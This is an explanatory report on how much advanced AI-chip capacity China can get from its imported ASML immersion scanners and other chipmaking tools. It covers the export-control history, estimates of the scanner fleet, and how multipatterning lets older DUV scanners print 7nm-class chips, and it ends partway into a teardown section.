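# How much advanced chip capacity China can build from the chipmaking tools it already has

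## Chip nodes, lithography tools and the export controls on them

China makes its own processors for artificial intelligence (AI), largely on foreign machines. The most important are scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The United States and its allies have never let China buy the best scanners, and since 2023 they have narrowed the range of others it can buy in stages. Scanners that arrived before each restriction are still in use in Chinese chip factories, or fabs. These scanners and the fabs' other chipmaking tools make up China's installed base, and the question is how much AI-relevant chip output China can get from it.

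Chinese-built scanners are unlikely to add much advanced chip capacity soon, so output over the next few years depends on imported machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses the history of the Dutch toolmaker ASML to estimate that China will have a scanner that can make 7nm chips in commercial volume in the mid-2030s. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis gave an earlier date, 2030, for fully Chinese scanners of the older, deep-ultraviolet type.

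### From wafer to AI accelerator

A chip starts as a small patch of a wafer, a polished silicon disc that measures 300mm across in modern fabs. The fab builds the circuits up in layers. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of metal or insulator, and another tool coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The scanner then projects that layer's pattern onto the resist from a master plate called a mask. Developing the resist turns it into a stencil, and an etching tool removes the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. Cleaning tools strip off the leftover material, inspection tools look for faults, and the cycle begins again. A modern 7nm processor takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that argues for tighter controls. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into separate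 pieces called dies.

A failure at any step can ruin a die. In its rule *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, justifies its limits on cleaning tools by noting that a nanometre-scale particle can short a circuit and disable the chip.

Analysts tend to count scanners first because they are the hardest tools to get from anyone but ASML. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of the world market for the most capable deep-ultraviolet machines at 90 percent, and AI Futures Project puts it at 98.7 percent. But Chinese fabs increasingly buy their etching, deposition and cleaning tools from domestic suppliers. A count of scanners gives only a ceiling on output, because a fab with more than enough scanners can still lack the right etching or inspection tools. Export controls cover the advanced versions of those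 tools as well.

The two kinds of chip that matter for AI are logic and DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Logic chips compute using transistors that switch on and off, connected by many layers of irregular wiring. DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on. It stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, with one transistor to control access, and repeats that cell billions of times in a regular grid. Logic and DRAM fabs use many of the same scanners, but their sequences of manufacturing steps differ so much that a fab built for one cannot simply switch to the other.

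An AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs large AI models, needs both logic and memory. Its logic dies perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies, beside the logic in the same package. Fedasiuk and Torres name logic, memory and packaging as China's three bottlenecks and judge logic the hardest to replicate. The scarcest of the three limits the number of finished accelerators, so surplus logic dies are of little use without memory to go with them.

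### What a node name means

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a length, such as 16nm, 7nm or 5nm, and call the generation a node. The labels once tracked a real dimension of the transistor. They no longer do. A better guide is the minimum metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next in the densest wiring layer. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from early 2023, gives these pitches for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads contract chipmaking:

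| TSMC node name | Minimum metal pitch |
|---|---|
| 16nm and 12nm | 64nm |
| 7nm | 40nm |
| 5nm | 28nm |

A node name such as "7nm" indicates how densely transistors are packed, and no part of the chip has to measure 7nm. A "7nm-class" process is about as dense as TSMC's 7nm process. Denser chips fit more computation into the same area and usually use less energy per operation. The name doesn't indicate cost or yield (the share of dies that work). TSMC began 7nm production in 2018 and now makes 2nm chips, while China's most advanced production is still 7nm-class.

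Unlike logic makers, DRAM makers name their processes by half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated lines in the memory grid. The figures for an 18nm DRAM process and a 16nm logic process are therefore not directly comparable.

### Immersion scanners and EUV

How fine a pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its optics. SemiAnalysis states the relation, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

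$$CD = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest printable feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ accounts for everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

The oldest deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use 248nm light. Later ones use 193nm light, at first through air with an aperture of up to 0.93. Immersion scanners, the most capable DUV type, also use 193nm light but hold a film of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k₁ at its limit, the formula then gives a minimum line width of about 36nm. Since a dense pattern needs a gap as wide as each line, the tightest pitch is about 72nm, far coarser than the 40nm pitch of TSMC's 7nm process. Chinese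 fabs reach finer pitches with multipatterning, which forms one dense layer through several exposures or extra processing steps.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shortens the wavelength to 13.5nm. Even with the smaller 0.33 aperture of ASML's standard EUV machines, the same formula gives about 10nm, so one exposure can do what takes an immersion scanner several. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine guides it with mirrors instead of lenses. Fedasiuk and Torres put the price at $150 million to $400 million per machine.

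Overlay also matters for the export rules. It is how accurately a scanner lines up one exposure with those before it, measured in nanometres. Each extra exposure in a layer can be misaligned, so a fab that relies on multipatterning needs good overlay more than most. ASML's newer immersion models use the same wavelength and aperture as its older ones and differ largely in overlay and speed.

### The companies

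The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. It also sells immersion scanners, including models such as the NXT:1980i and NXT:2000i. Nikon of Japan is the only other commercial supplier of immersion scanners.

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It was selling 7nm chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces China's 7nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms had bought from ASML and stockpiled. SMIC calls its two 7nm-class processes N+2 and N+3.

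Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, is SMIC's main customer for these processes and designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators. It also backs a growing network of fabs. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Hua Hong is another large Chinese foundry group, known mainly for older nodes. Its subsidiary HLMC (Shanghai Huali Microelectronics Corporation) makes the group's more advanced logic chips. SemiAnalysis lists both among the owners of DUV scanners that China could in principle switch to 7nm production. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's leading DRAM maker, which makes it the obvious domestic source of memory for HBM.

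### The controls in force

Some American controls restrict listed types of chipmaking tool for every buyer in China. Others restrict a much wider range of goods, but only for companies on the Entity List, a US register of firms that suppliers need a licence to serve, or for fabs that the exporter knows to be making advanced chips. Patel and colleagues found that by late 2024 Japan and the Netherlands had largely matched the restrictions on listed tools but had not adopted those on buyers, a mismatch that accounts for most of the gaps in the controls.

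In 2019, the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has entered the country since, according to AI Futures Project. Dutch policy still allowed every Chinese fab to buy any immersion model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It listed a first set of chipmaking tools, all of them deposition machines, and required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that a supplier knows is going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. Logic chips counted as advanced if they were made at the 16/14nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. From 12 October, American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to support such fabs, including by servicing their tools. The bureau reviews applications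 for Chinese-owned fabs with a presumption of denial, and those for American and allied companies' fabs in China case by case.

The restrictions on buyers mostly did not cover Dutch scanners. They applied to a foreign-made tool only if more than 25 percent of it was of US origin, and ASML stated that its systems contained so little American technology that it could keep shipping every non-EUV model from the Netherlands. SMIC could still order the newest immersion scanner.

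In January 2023 the US, Japanese and Dutch governments informally agreed to restrict scanners above certain performance thresholds. Japan's licensing rule followed in July and the Dutch one in September. The Dutch rule required a licence for the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. Sales of the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to any Chinese buyer still needed no Dutch licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its second major rule in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. The rule sorts immersion scanners by "dedicated chuck overlay", the alignment error between two layers printed by the same scanner with the wafer on the same holder. One band covers overlays up to 1.50nm and includes the NXT:2000i and its successors. The other covers overlays from 1.50nm to 2.4nm and includes the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

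For the older models, the rule removed the 25 percent allowance for American content. A scanner with any American content now needs a US licence, but only if it will help develop or produce advanced chips and the exporting country has no equivalent control. ASML could therefore no longer send an NXT:1980i to SMIC's 7nm lines without a US licence, but a fab that made only older chips could still buy one freely.

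The same rule helped CXMT, whose 18nm half-pitch DRAM process had fallen under the 2022 controls. Patel and colleagues report that a new method of calculating half-pitch put the process just above the threshold, though the process itself had not changed. CXMT also renamed it from 17nm or 18.5nm to 19nm.

In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its own export licensing to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography tools. The US exception for countries with equivalent controls then applied, so the Dutch government took over decisions on these sales. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the two-year delay after the first US rule let Chinese chipmakers stockpile tools.

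In December 2024, a further US rule covered software that could unlock DUV scanners for multipatterning and what Fedasiuk and Torres call node-agnostic tools, which serve both old and new processes. The same package restricted sales of HBM to China. In 2026, AI Futures Project wrote that SMIC was cut off from new ASML immersion machines but that China could still import the NXT:1980Di, an older immersion scanner.

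That distinction between buyers works only if listed fabs can't use the tools that unlisted fabs import. Patel and colleagues describe two neighbouring SMIC buildings connected by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building is on the Entity List, while the other is free to import tools for older processes. In September 2025 the United States issued a rule to extend its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026), relaying a Reuters report in June, said that Washington had held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List.

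None of the main changes in the newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns lithography tools. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists these changes: licences for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, wider licensing of chip exports, stricter checks on foundries' customers, and the repeal of most of an earlier rule on AI chips.

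Trade in the older scanners continues under Dutch licence. ASML expects about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026 to come from China, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The MATCH Act, a US bill that would restrict these sales further, was still a proposal on 4 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

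## How many usable tools China has

Published figures for China's chipmaking machines range from dozens to 1,400, largely because they include different sets of machines. The widest count covers every machine that ASML has installed in China, including measuring equipment. Others cover only DUV scanners, or only immersion scanners. The most important count for AI chips is smaller still, because it includes only immersion scanners that are accurate enough for 7nm-class work and belong to companies that do it. ASML reports its worldwide sales of each machine type and its revenue from China, but not how many immersion scanners it sells there, so outsiders have to estimate that number from other data.

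### The 1,400 and 600 figures

The figure of 1,400 comes from Shen Bo, ASML's China president, who told a Chinese news site in November 2023 that ASML would have installed that many lithography and metrology machines in China by the end of the year (TMTPost, *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China*, 2023). Metrology machines measure wafers but don't print patterns on them. The total also counts machines delivered since 1988, when ASML made its first delivery to China, so it may include some that fabs have since retired.

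Shen did not say how many of the 1,400 were lithography machines. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists worldwide sales of 535 systems that year, including 327 lithography machines. At that ratio, about 850 of the 1,400 would be lithography machines, or about 1,000 at the 2024 ratio. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) gives a guess of fewer than 600 but no reasoning.

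The same article took the claim in its title from the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes. ASML told Tom's Hardware that the claim was a mistranslation and that 600 was the number of DUV machines it aimed to be able to build each year for customers worldwide. Shen had spoken of capacity for 500 to 600 a year by the end of 2025 or early 2026. Actual sales were much lower, at 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024 and 279 in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's annual report.

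Even a correct count of DUV machines would be far larger than a count of immersion scanners, because it would also include the older 248nm and dry 193nm machines. ASML's DUV total also includes its i-line machines, which use light of an even longer wavelength. Of the 374 machines ASML counted in its DUV sales for 2024, only 129 were immersion scanners.

The best evidence on China's part of these sales is the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee favours much tighter controls, but its figures come from data that it obtained from ASML and four other toolmakers. It gives China's share of the machines that ASML sold in each year:

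| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The 2024 shares are consistent with ASML's published totals. Seventy percent of 129 immersion scanners is about 90, and 64 percent of the other 245 DUV machines is about 157. The total of 247 is 59 percent of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold that year. For 2023, ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024* gives 449 lithography machines, and China's 44 percent share is about 198. China therefore received about 445 lithography machines in two years, and with earlier deliveries its DUV fleet today must be well above 600.

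### Immersion scanners by year

Fedasiuk and Torres, in their April 2026 American Enterprise Institute report, put China's immersion fleet at "several hundred" machines but don't show how they reached that number. They do work out a figure for 2024, which is also about 90 scanners, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, a December 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, uses the same 70 percent share and gives no fleet total. The agreement between the three sources is weak confirmation, because only the House committee says it saw ASML's unit sales to China.

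AI Futures Project reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It doesn't specify the type, but it must mean immersion scanners, since China bought more than 180 DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, from summer 2026, puts ASML's deliveries of immersion scanners at roughly 130 in a typical year. At that rate, China's 45 percent share in 2023 would be just under 60 scanners. Subtracting the 2023 and 2024 figures from AI Futures Project's total of 180 leaves about 30 for 2021 and 2022 together.

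Nobody has published China's share of immersion scanner sales for 2025 or 2026, so it has to be estimated from China's share of ASML's revenue. According to Counterpoint Research's *ASML's 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025*, China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's system revenue in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024. Tom's Hardware gives 33 percent for 2025 and about 20 percent for 2026. In 2023 and 2024, China's share of immersion scanners was 1.6 to 1.7 times its share of system revenue. If the same ratio applies to 2025 and 2026, China bought about 70 of the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2025 and will buy about 40 in 2026.

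| Period | ASML immersion scanners to China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | about 30 | remainder of AI Futures Project's total |
| 2023 | about 60 | 45% of roughly 130 |
| 2024 | about 90 | 70% of 129 |
| 2025 | about 70 | estimate from revenue share |
| 2026 | about 40 | estimate from expected revenue share |

That makes about 180 scanners by the end of 2024, 250 by the end of 2025 and 290 by the end of 2026. The estimates in the last two rows are the least reliable. They may be too low, because EUV machines, which China can't buy, made up a growing share of ASML's revenue in 2025. This pushed China's share of revenue down faster than its share of immersion scanners.

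The total leaves out ASML scanners that arrived before 2021, any that Chinese fabs bought second-hand from other chipmakers, and Nikon scanners. Nikon can't add many. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that Nikon sold 11 immersion systems worldwide in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next financial year. Comparing those 11 with ASML's 129 gives ASML about 92 percent of the market by units, closer to Fedasiuk and Torres' 90 percent than to AI Futures Project's 98.7 percent. Chinese-made immersion scanners would also add few, with about five planned for 2026.

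Other errors could make the count too high. The committee describes its China data as sales to facilities in the country, which could include foreign-owned fabs. Chinese engineers may also have taken some scanners apart for study or spare parts. With these corrections, a reasonable estimate is 250 to 350 immersion scanners at the end of 2026, which is consistent with Fedasiuk and Torres' "several hundred".

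### Why money is a poor guide

China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to figures from the trade body SEMI cited by Tom's Hardware. If Fedasiuk and Torres' valuation is right, $5 billion to $7 billion of that, or 10 to 14 percent, went on immersion scanners. The rest went on dry lithography machines and every other kind of tool, much of it for older chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts China's spending with five large foreign toolmakers that year at $38 billion, but its figure includes servicing and follows the companies' financial years.

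Spending can also rise while the quality of the machines falls. China's purchases of ASML systems grew by 40 percent in 2024, to €8.9 billion. That year, export restrictions cut Chinese orders for two of ASML's best immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, to zero. Chinese fabs bought more of the older NXT:1980i and more dry machines.

Deliveries can lag orders by a year or more, so a jump in sales may reflect earlier plans. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in October 2023 that most of the machines delivered to Chinese customers that year had been ordered in 2022. ASML had filled fewer than half of those customers' orders over the previous two years, because demand elsewhere exceeded its output. When other customers postponed deliveries, ASML sent the machines to China. Wennink said they were for "mature and mid-critical nodes".

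China's share of ASML's sales also depends on what other countries buy. In 2024, China bought 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines but accounted for 36 percent of its total revenue, because other countries bought the expensive EUV machines. The 36 percent figure is lower than China's 41 percent share of system sales because total revenue includes servicing. China's share is expected to be 20 percent in 2026, but Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives this as a share of total sales, and Tom's Hardware as a share of system sales.

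ASML's forecasts of China's share of its revenue have been unreliable. In July 2025 the company expected China to provide about 25 percent of that year's revenue, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026). China provided 33 percent for the year and 36 percent in the final quarter. The 2026 forecast looks less likely to be too low, because China's share fell to about 14 percent in the second quarter.

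Spending on tools can grow much faster than advanced capacity, and the clearest evidence comes from the House committee. It finds that Chinese spending with the five toolmakers rose by 66 percent between 2022 and 2024, while China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown only a little since 2020. Much of the spending was on tools for making memory or 28nm and older chips. Some of those tools could later be used for advanced production, so spending still gives some indication of potential output.

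### Which scanners can do 7nm-class work

The committee and AI Futures Project describe what ASML's main immersion models can make when a fab uses multipatterning:

| Model | Finest chips it can make | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 22nm | the first NXT model, from the late 2000s |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 7nm-class | 1980i orders nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 |
| NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | 5nm-class, in some cases 3nm-class | in China from before the restrictions |

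The last row overstates what is practical. ASML told the committee that making 3nm to 5nm chips would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

The NXT:1980i comes in several versions. AI Futures Project dates the 1980Di to 2015 and reports that China has imported it in large numbers. Fedasiuk and Torres believe that most of the scanners China bought in 2024 are from the newer 1980Fi series. ASML has sold 7nm-capable models for more than a decade, so most of the scanners it has delivered to China since 2021 can probably do 7nm-class work, and excluding the models that can't removes few machines from the total.

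Many more tools have to be excluded because of who owns them. A fab can use an NXT:1980i for either 28nm or 7nm chips, as Ball (2025) explained in testimony to Congress, but most Chinese owners use theirs for older chips or for memory. No public source counts the immersion scanners at SMIC's 7nm-class lines or at the fabs in Huawei's network.

Sales to companies under US restrictions give a rough ceiling for a single year. In 2024 ASML received $2.98 billion from Chinese companies that were on a restricted list when they bought. Fedasiuk and Torres' valuation implies $55 million to $78 million per immersion scanner, so the money would have paid for at most about 40 to 55 of them. The real number must be lower, because the sum also covers dry machines. Some of the buyers, such as the flash memory maker YMTC, don't make processors. But the sum leaves out three companies that the committee links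 to Huawei (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn), because the United States listed them only in December 2024.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* refers to "dozens" of high-end DUV machines behind China's most advanced lines, in which it includes 14nm and 10nm as well as 7nm. This figure is loose but fits the sales data. China therefore has perhaps 250 to 350 immersion scanners. Most are technically able to make 7nm-class chips, but probably only dozens do.

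### How upgrades improve an older scanner

A scanner can become more accurate without any change to its light or aperture. During exposure, a moving stage carries the wafer and must bring each part of it to almost exactly the same position under the lens as for earlier layers. Sensors read alignment marks on the wafer, and a control system corrects the stage's movement. Vibration, wear and heat cause errors. ASML notes that at the nanometre scale, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have large effects.

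Replacing these parts reduces overlay errors, so the fab scraps fewer wafers. A better stage vibrates and drifts less, better sensors find the marks more precisely, and better controls correct more of the remaining error. An upgrade can also make the machine faster. ASML sells such upgrades to customers around the world, and heise's *Lithography systems* describes how it replaces modules in older machines to raise their speed or the fab's yield.

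ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on its tools in China but can upgrade them only within narrow limits. Chinese fabs, including SMIC's, therefore buy stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets, according to a December 2025 Financial Times investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware. Some of the parts come from scanners that dealers have dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts.

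These upgrades add no scanners, but they make a scanner's model name a less reliable guide to its quality. An NXT:1980i with a better stage may align layers more accurately than its original specification, while a worn one with unofficial parts may align them less accurately. Tom's Hardware doesn't say how many scanners were upgraded or what overlay they achieve, so the effect on capacity is unknown. It expects yield and throughput to improve gradually, but DUV to remain well behind EUV on cost and efficiency.

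### The rest of the production line

According to the House committee, making a chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment. Multipatterning increases the load on many of them, because the extra patterns need their own deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. A fab that moves its scanners from 28nm to 7nm-class chips may therefore run short of other tools before it runs short of scanners.

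One of these tools, the track, coats the wafer with photoresist, bakes it, and develops the pattern after exposure. Fabs buy the scanner and track together because the two have to match mechanically and thermally, so a second-hand scanner is of little use without a suitable track. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. The best Chinese supplier, Kingsemi, has reached 28nm-class work.

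The main foreign suppliers of etching and deposition tools are Tokyo Electron and two American companies, Lam Research and Applied Materials. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and metrology. In 2025, Chinese suppliers won more than 40 percent of Chinese fabs' spending on etching and thin-film deposition tools, but 25 percent of spending on metrology tools. Inspection is therefore a more likely bottleneck than etching, though these shares don't show whether the Chinese tools work at 7nm.

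China has been able to import much of this equipment legally. The American controls that apply to the whole country cover more than three dozen types of tool, all of which only advanced fabs need. Unlisted companies that make older chips can still buy, without a licence, many etching, deposition, cleaning, annealing and inspection tools that also work for advanced chips.

Even SMIC has received American equipment since the US added it to the Entity List in December 2020. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker requested 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 110, denied 22, and either returned the rest without a decision or had not yet decided on them. It also approved 39 of a second toolmaker's 66 requests. The committee thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced, but its data doesn't identify them.

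For a time, US export rules also depended on where a tool was built. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that Lam could not ship a particular advanced etching chamber to China from its American factories. It could legally sell the same chamber from its Malaysian factory, even to an advanced logic fab, as long as no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. The United States has since extended its rules to tools made in Malaysia and several other countries, but any that reached China earlier are still part of its installed base.

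### Moving tools and wafers between lines

The number of scanners China could devote to 7nm-class chips depends on how easily fabs can share equipment. The best-known case is a pair of linked SMIC buildings, only one of which is on the Entity List. They are in effect a single fab because an overhead track, which Patel and colleagues call a wafer bridge, connects them. A wafer could start in the listed building, cross the bridge for a step on a tool that SMIC may import only for the other building, and then return. The tool would stay in place, so its calibration would not be disturbed.

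Patel and colleagues treat such sharing as obvious, but they present no record of wafers being moved this way. The bridge makes sharing easy, but SMIC could also use it for ordinary production, so its existence doesn't prove how much sharing happens.

Fabs can also move the tools themselves. A supplier may deliver a machine to a warehouse, and the buyer can later send it to any fab. A company may also transfer a machine from a mature line to an advanced one. Scanners are harder to relocate than most tools because they must be matched to a track again and recalibrated. Several new fabs are so close to restricted ones that distance would not be an obstacle. Pengjin High-Tech, which was not on the Entity List in 2024, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips in Huawei's network. Another fab, Pensun, is next to an SMIC site.

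Related companies can also split up their tool purchases. CXMT, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, was a leading customer of four of the five toolmakers the committee studied. Changxin Jidian, an unrestricted company with the same ultimate owner, was a customer of all five. The committee says the two companies support each other's work.

Lam's sales show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Companies already under restrictions provided 29 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent. The committee infers that Lam may have shifted sales from restricted companies to substitute buyers that Washington had not yet listed. The data can't show whether those buyers later transferred the tools to other companies.

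Many of China's immersion scanners belong to memory makers, whose other equipment doesn't suit logic production. Others are used to make 28nm chips that customers are already waiting for. An estimate of capacity therefore shouldn't treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. Patel and colleagues conclude that export rules should do so, which is sensible because regulators have little means of checking where a tool ends up.

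## How older scanners print 7nm and 5nm-class chips

Most of China's immersion scanners can make 7nm-class chips, but these take more work per layer than the 28nm chips many of the scanners make now. One exposure can print even the densest wiring at 28nm, while the densest 7nm-class layers need multipatterning. Multipatterning has no sharp cut-off at 7nm or 5nm. Each further shrink adds steps and leaves less room for alignment errors, so the practical limit depends on how much cost and waste a chipmaker will accept.

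### The limit of one exposure

The floor of 0.25 for k₁ in the Rayleigh criterion comes from the way a repeating pattern scatters light. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light passing through it into separate beams, and finer lines send the beams out at wider angles. A single beam would light the wafer evenly, so the lens has to catch at least two, which interfere to make bright and dark stripes. On the scale that numerical aperture uses, neighbouring beams lie λ/p apart for lines of pitch p, and the lens accepts a total range of 2NA. The finest printable pitch is therefore:

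$$p_{\min} = \frac{\lambda}{2\,NA} = \frac{193}{2 \times 1.35} \approx 71.5\ \text{nm}$$

At exactly this pitch, the two beams only just pass through opposite edges of the lens, and a tiny error in focus or dose ruins the pattern. Fabs therefore stop at about 76 to 80nm, where k₁ is 0.27 to 0.28. The lighting that suits such fine lines works best when they all run in one direction, so the densest wiring layers consist of parallel lines, each layer at right angles to the one below.

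SMIC's newest process fits this limit. In the SemiAnalysis teardown *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that several of its middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82nm. They note that advanced chipmakers generally design such layers right at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

### Repeated exposure and etching

The most direct way past the limit is to divide a layer's pattern between two masks, a method called litho-etch-litho-etch. To make lines 40nm apart, the fab puts every second line on the first mask, where the lines are 80nm apart and the scanner can print them. It exposes and develops the resist, then etches those lines into a hard mask, a durable film beneath the resist. It strips the resist, coats the wafer again and exposes it through the second mask, shifted by 40nm. A second etch adds the missing lines to the hard mask, and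 a final etch transfers the whole pattern into the layer below.

The fab has to etch between the two exposures. If the scanner exposed the same resist twice, the bright stripes of the second image would fall on the dark stripes of the first, and all of the resist would receive the same dose.

With three masks the same method could in principle reach 25 to 27nm. But each mask needs another pass through the scanner, and the distance between neighbouring lines depends on how accurately the exposures line up (overlay). If the lines and gaps are each 20nm wide and the second exposure lands 2nm too far to the right, the gap on one side of each new line shrinks to 18nm and the other grows to 22nm. Small differences like this change how fast signals travel, and a large enough error joins two wires that should be separate.

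Overlay errors accumulate as the fab adds masks. If it aligns each mask to the one before and the errors are independent, the typical error between the first pattern and the last grows with the number of alignments, n:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n}$$

An error of 2nm per alignment becomes 2.8nm after two alignments and 4nm after four. Fabs can stop this growth by aligning every mask to the same reference marks, though two patterns that are each off by 2nm will still typically be misaligned with each other by 2.8nm. Extra masks also create more chances for a bad alignment. If each alignment were good enough on 99 percent of dies, all ten alignments in a ten-mask process would be good enough on only about 90 percent.

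The overlay limits in the American export rules, 1.50nm and 2.4nm, are for exposures made on a single scanner. A fab that uses a different scanner for the second exposure usually gets a larger error.

### Spacer patterning

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets two lines from each printed line without a second alignment. To make lines 40nm apart, a fab would proceed as follows:

1. The scanner prints sacrificial lines, known as mandrels, 80nm apart, and the fab trims each to a width of 20nm.
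2. A deposition tool covers the mandrels and the floor between them with an even film 20nm thick.
3. An etching tool cuts straight down through the film until only the parts on the mandrels' side walls remain. These are the spacers.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels, which leaves two spacers for every mandrel, 40nm apart.
5. The fab uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

The film's thickness now sets the position of the lines, and deposition tools control thickness much more precisely than scanners control alignment. But if a mandrel comes out 2nm too wide, the gap where it stood is 22nm and the next one is 18nm, so wide and narrow gaps alternate across the chip.

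Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the same sequence twice. The first set of spacers serves as mandrels for a second set, so each printed line becomes four. An immersion scanner can easily print mandrels 130nm apart, which give spacers 65nm apart after the first round and 32.5nm apart after the second. The harder steps are deposition and etching, whose errors combine over the two rounds, and the inspection needed to catch those errors.

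| Method | Passes to form the lines | Finest pitch in principle | What sets the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 76–80nm | optics |
| Litho-etch-litho-etch | 2 | 38–40nm | overlay |
| SADP | 1, plus cuts | 38–40nm | mandrel width and film thickness |
| SAQP | 1, plus cuts | 19–20nm | mandrel width and two film thicknesses |

### Cut masks

The single pass in the table understates the number of exposures a layer needs. Spacers can produce only long parallel lines that join in loops around the ends of the mandrels, but a circuit needs many short, separate wires. The fab therefore makes further exposures with cut masks, which mark where lines should end. If two cuts are too close together for one exposure, the fab has to put them on separate masks, so a single layer can need several cut passes.

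Cuts also bring back the alignment problem. Each cut must remove the full width of its line without damaging the lines on either side, so its edges must fall within the neighbouring gaps. If lines and gaps are equally wide, a cut with its edges aimed at the middle of the gaps has a margin of a quarter of the pitch on each side, or about 10nm for a 40nm pitch and 8nm for a 32.5nm pitch. That margin has to cover overlay error, variation in the size of the cut and uneven spacers. Fabs can widen it by making neighbouring lines from different materials, so that etching one leaves the other intact, but this adds steps. Vias, the vertical connections between wiring layers, must be placed just as accurately.

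EUV avoids much of this work, because the exposure that prints the wires can also print their ends.

### The Kirin 9030 teardown

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, first identified SMIC's 7nm work in a Bitcoin-mining chip. *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, which Abt wrote for the firm, explains that DUV tools can make 7nm features, but only with a much more complex process. It adds that taking a chip apart reveals its structures, materials and dimensions, but not which machines made it. Claims about patterning methods are therefore inferred from measured pitches.

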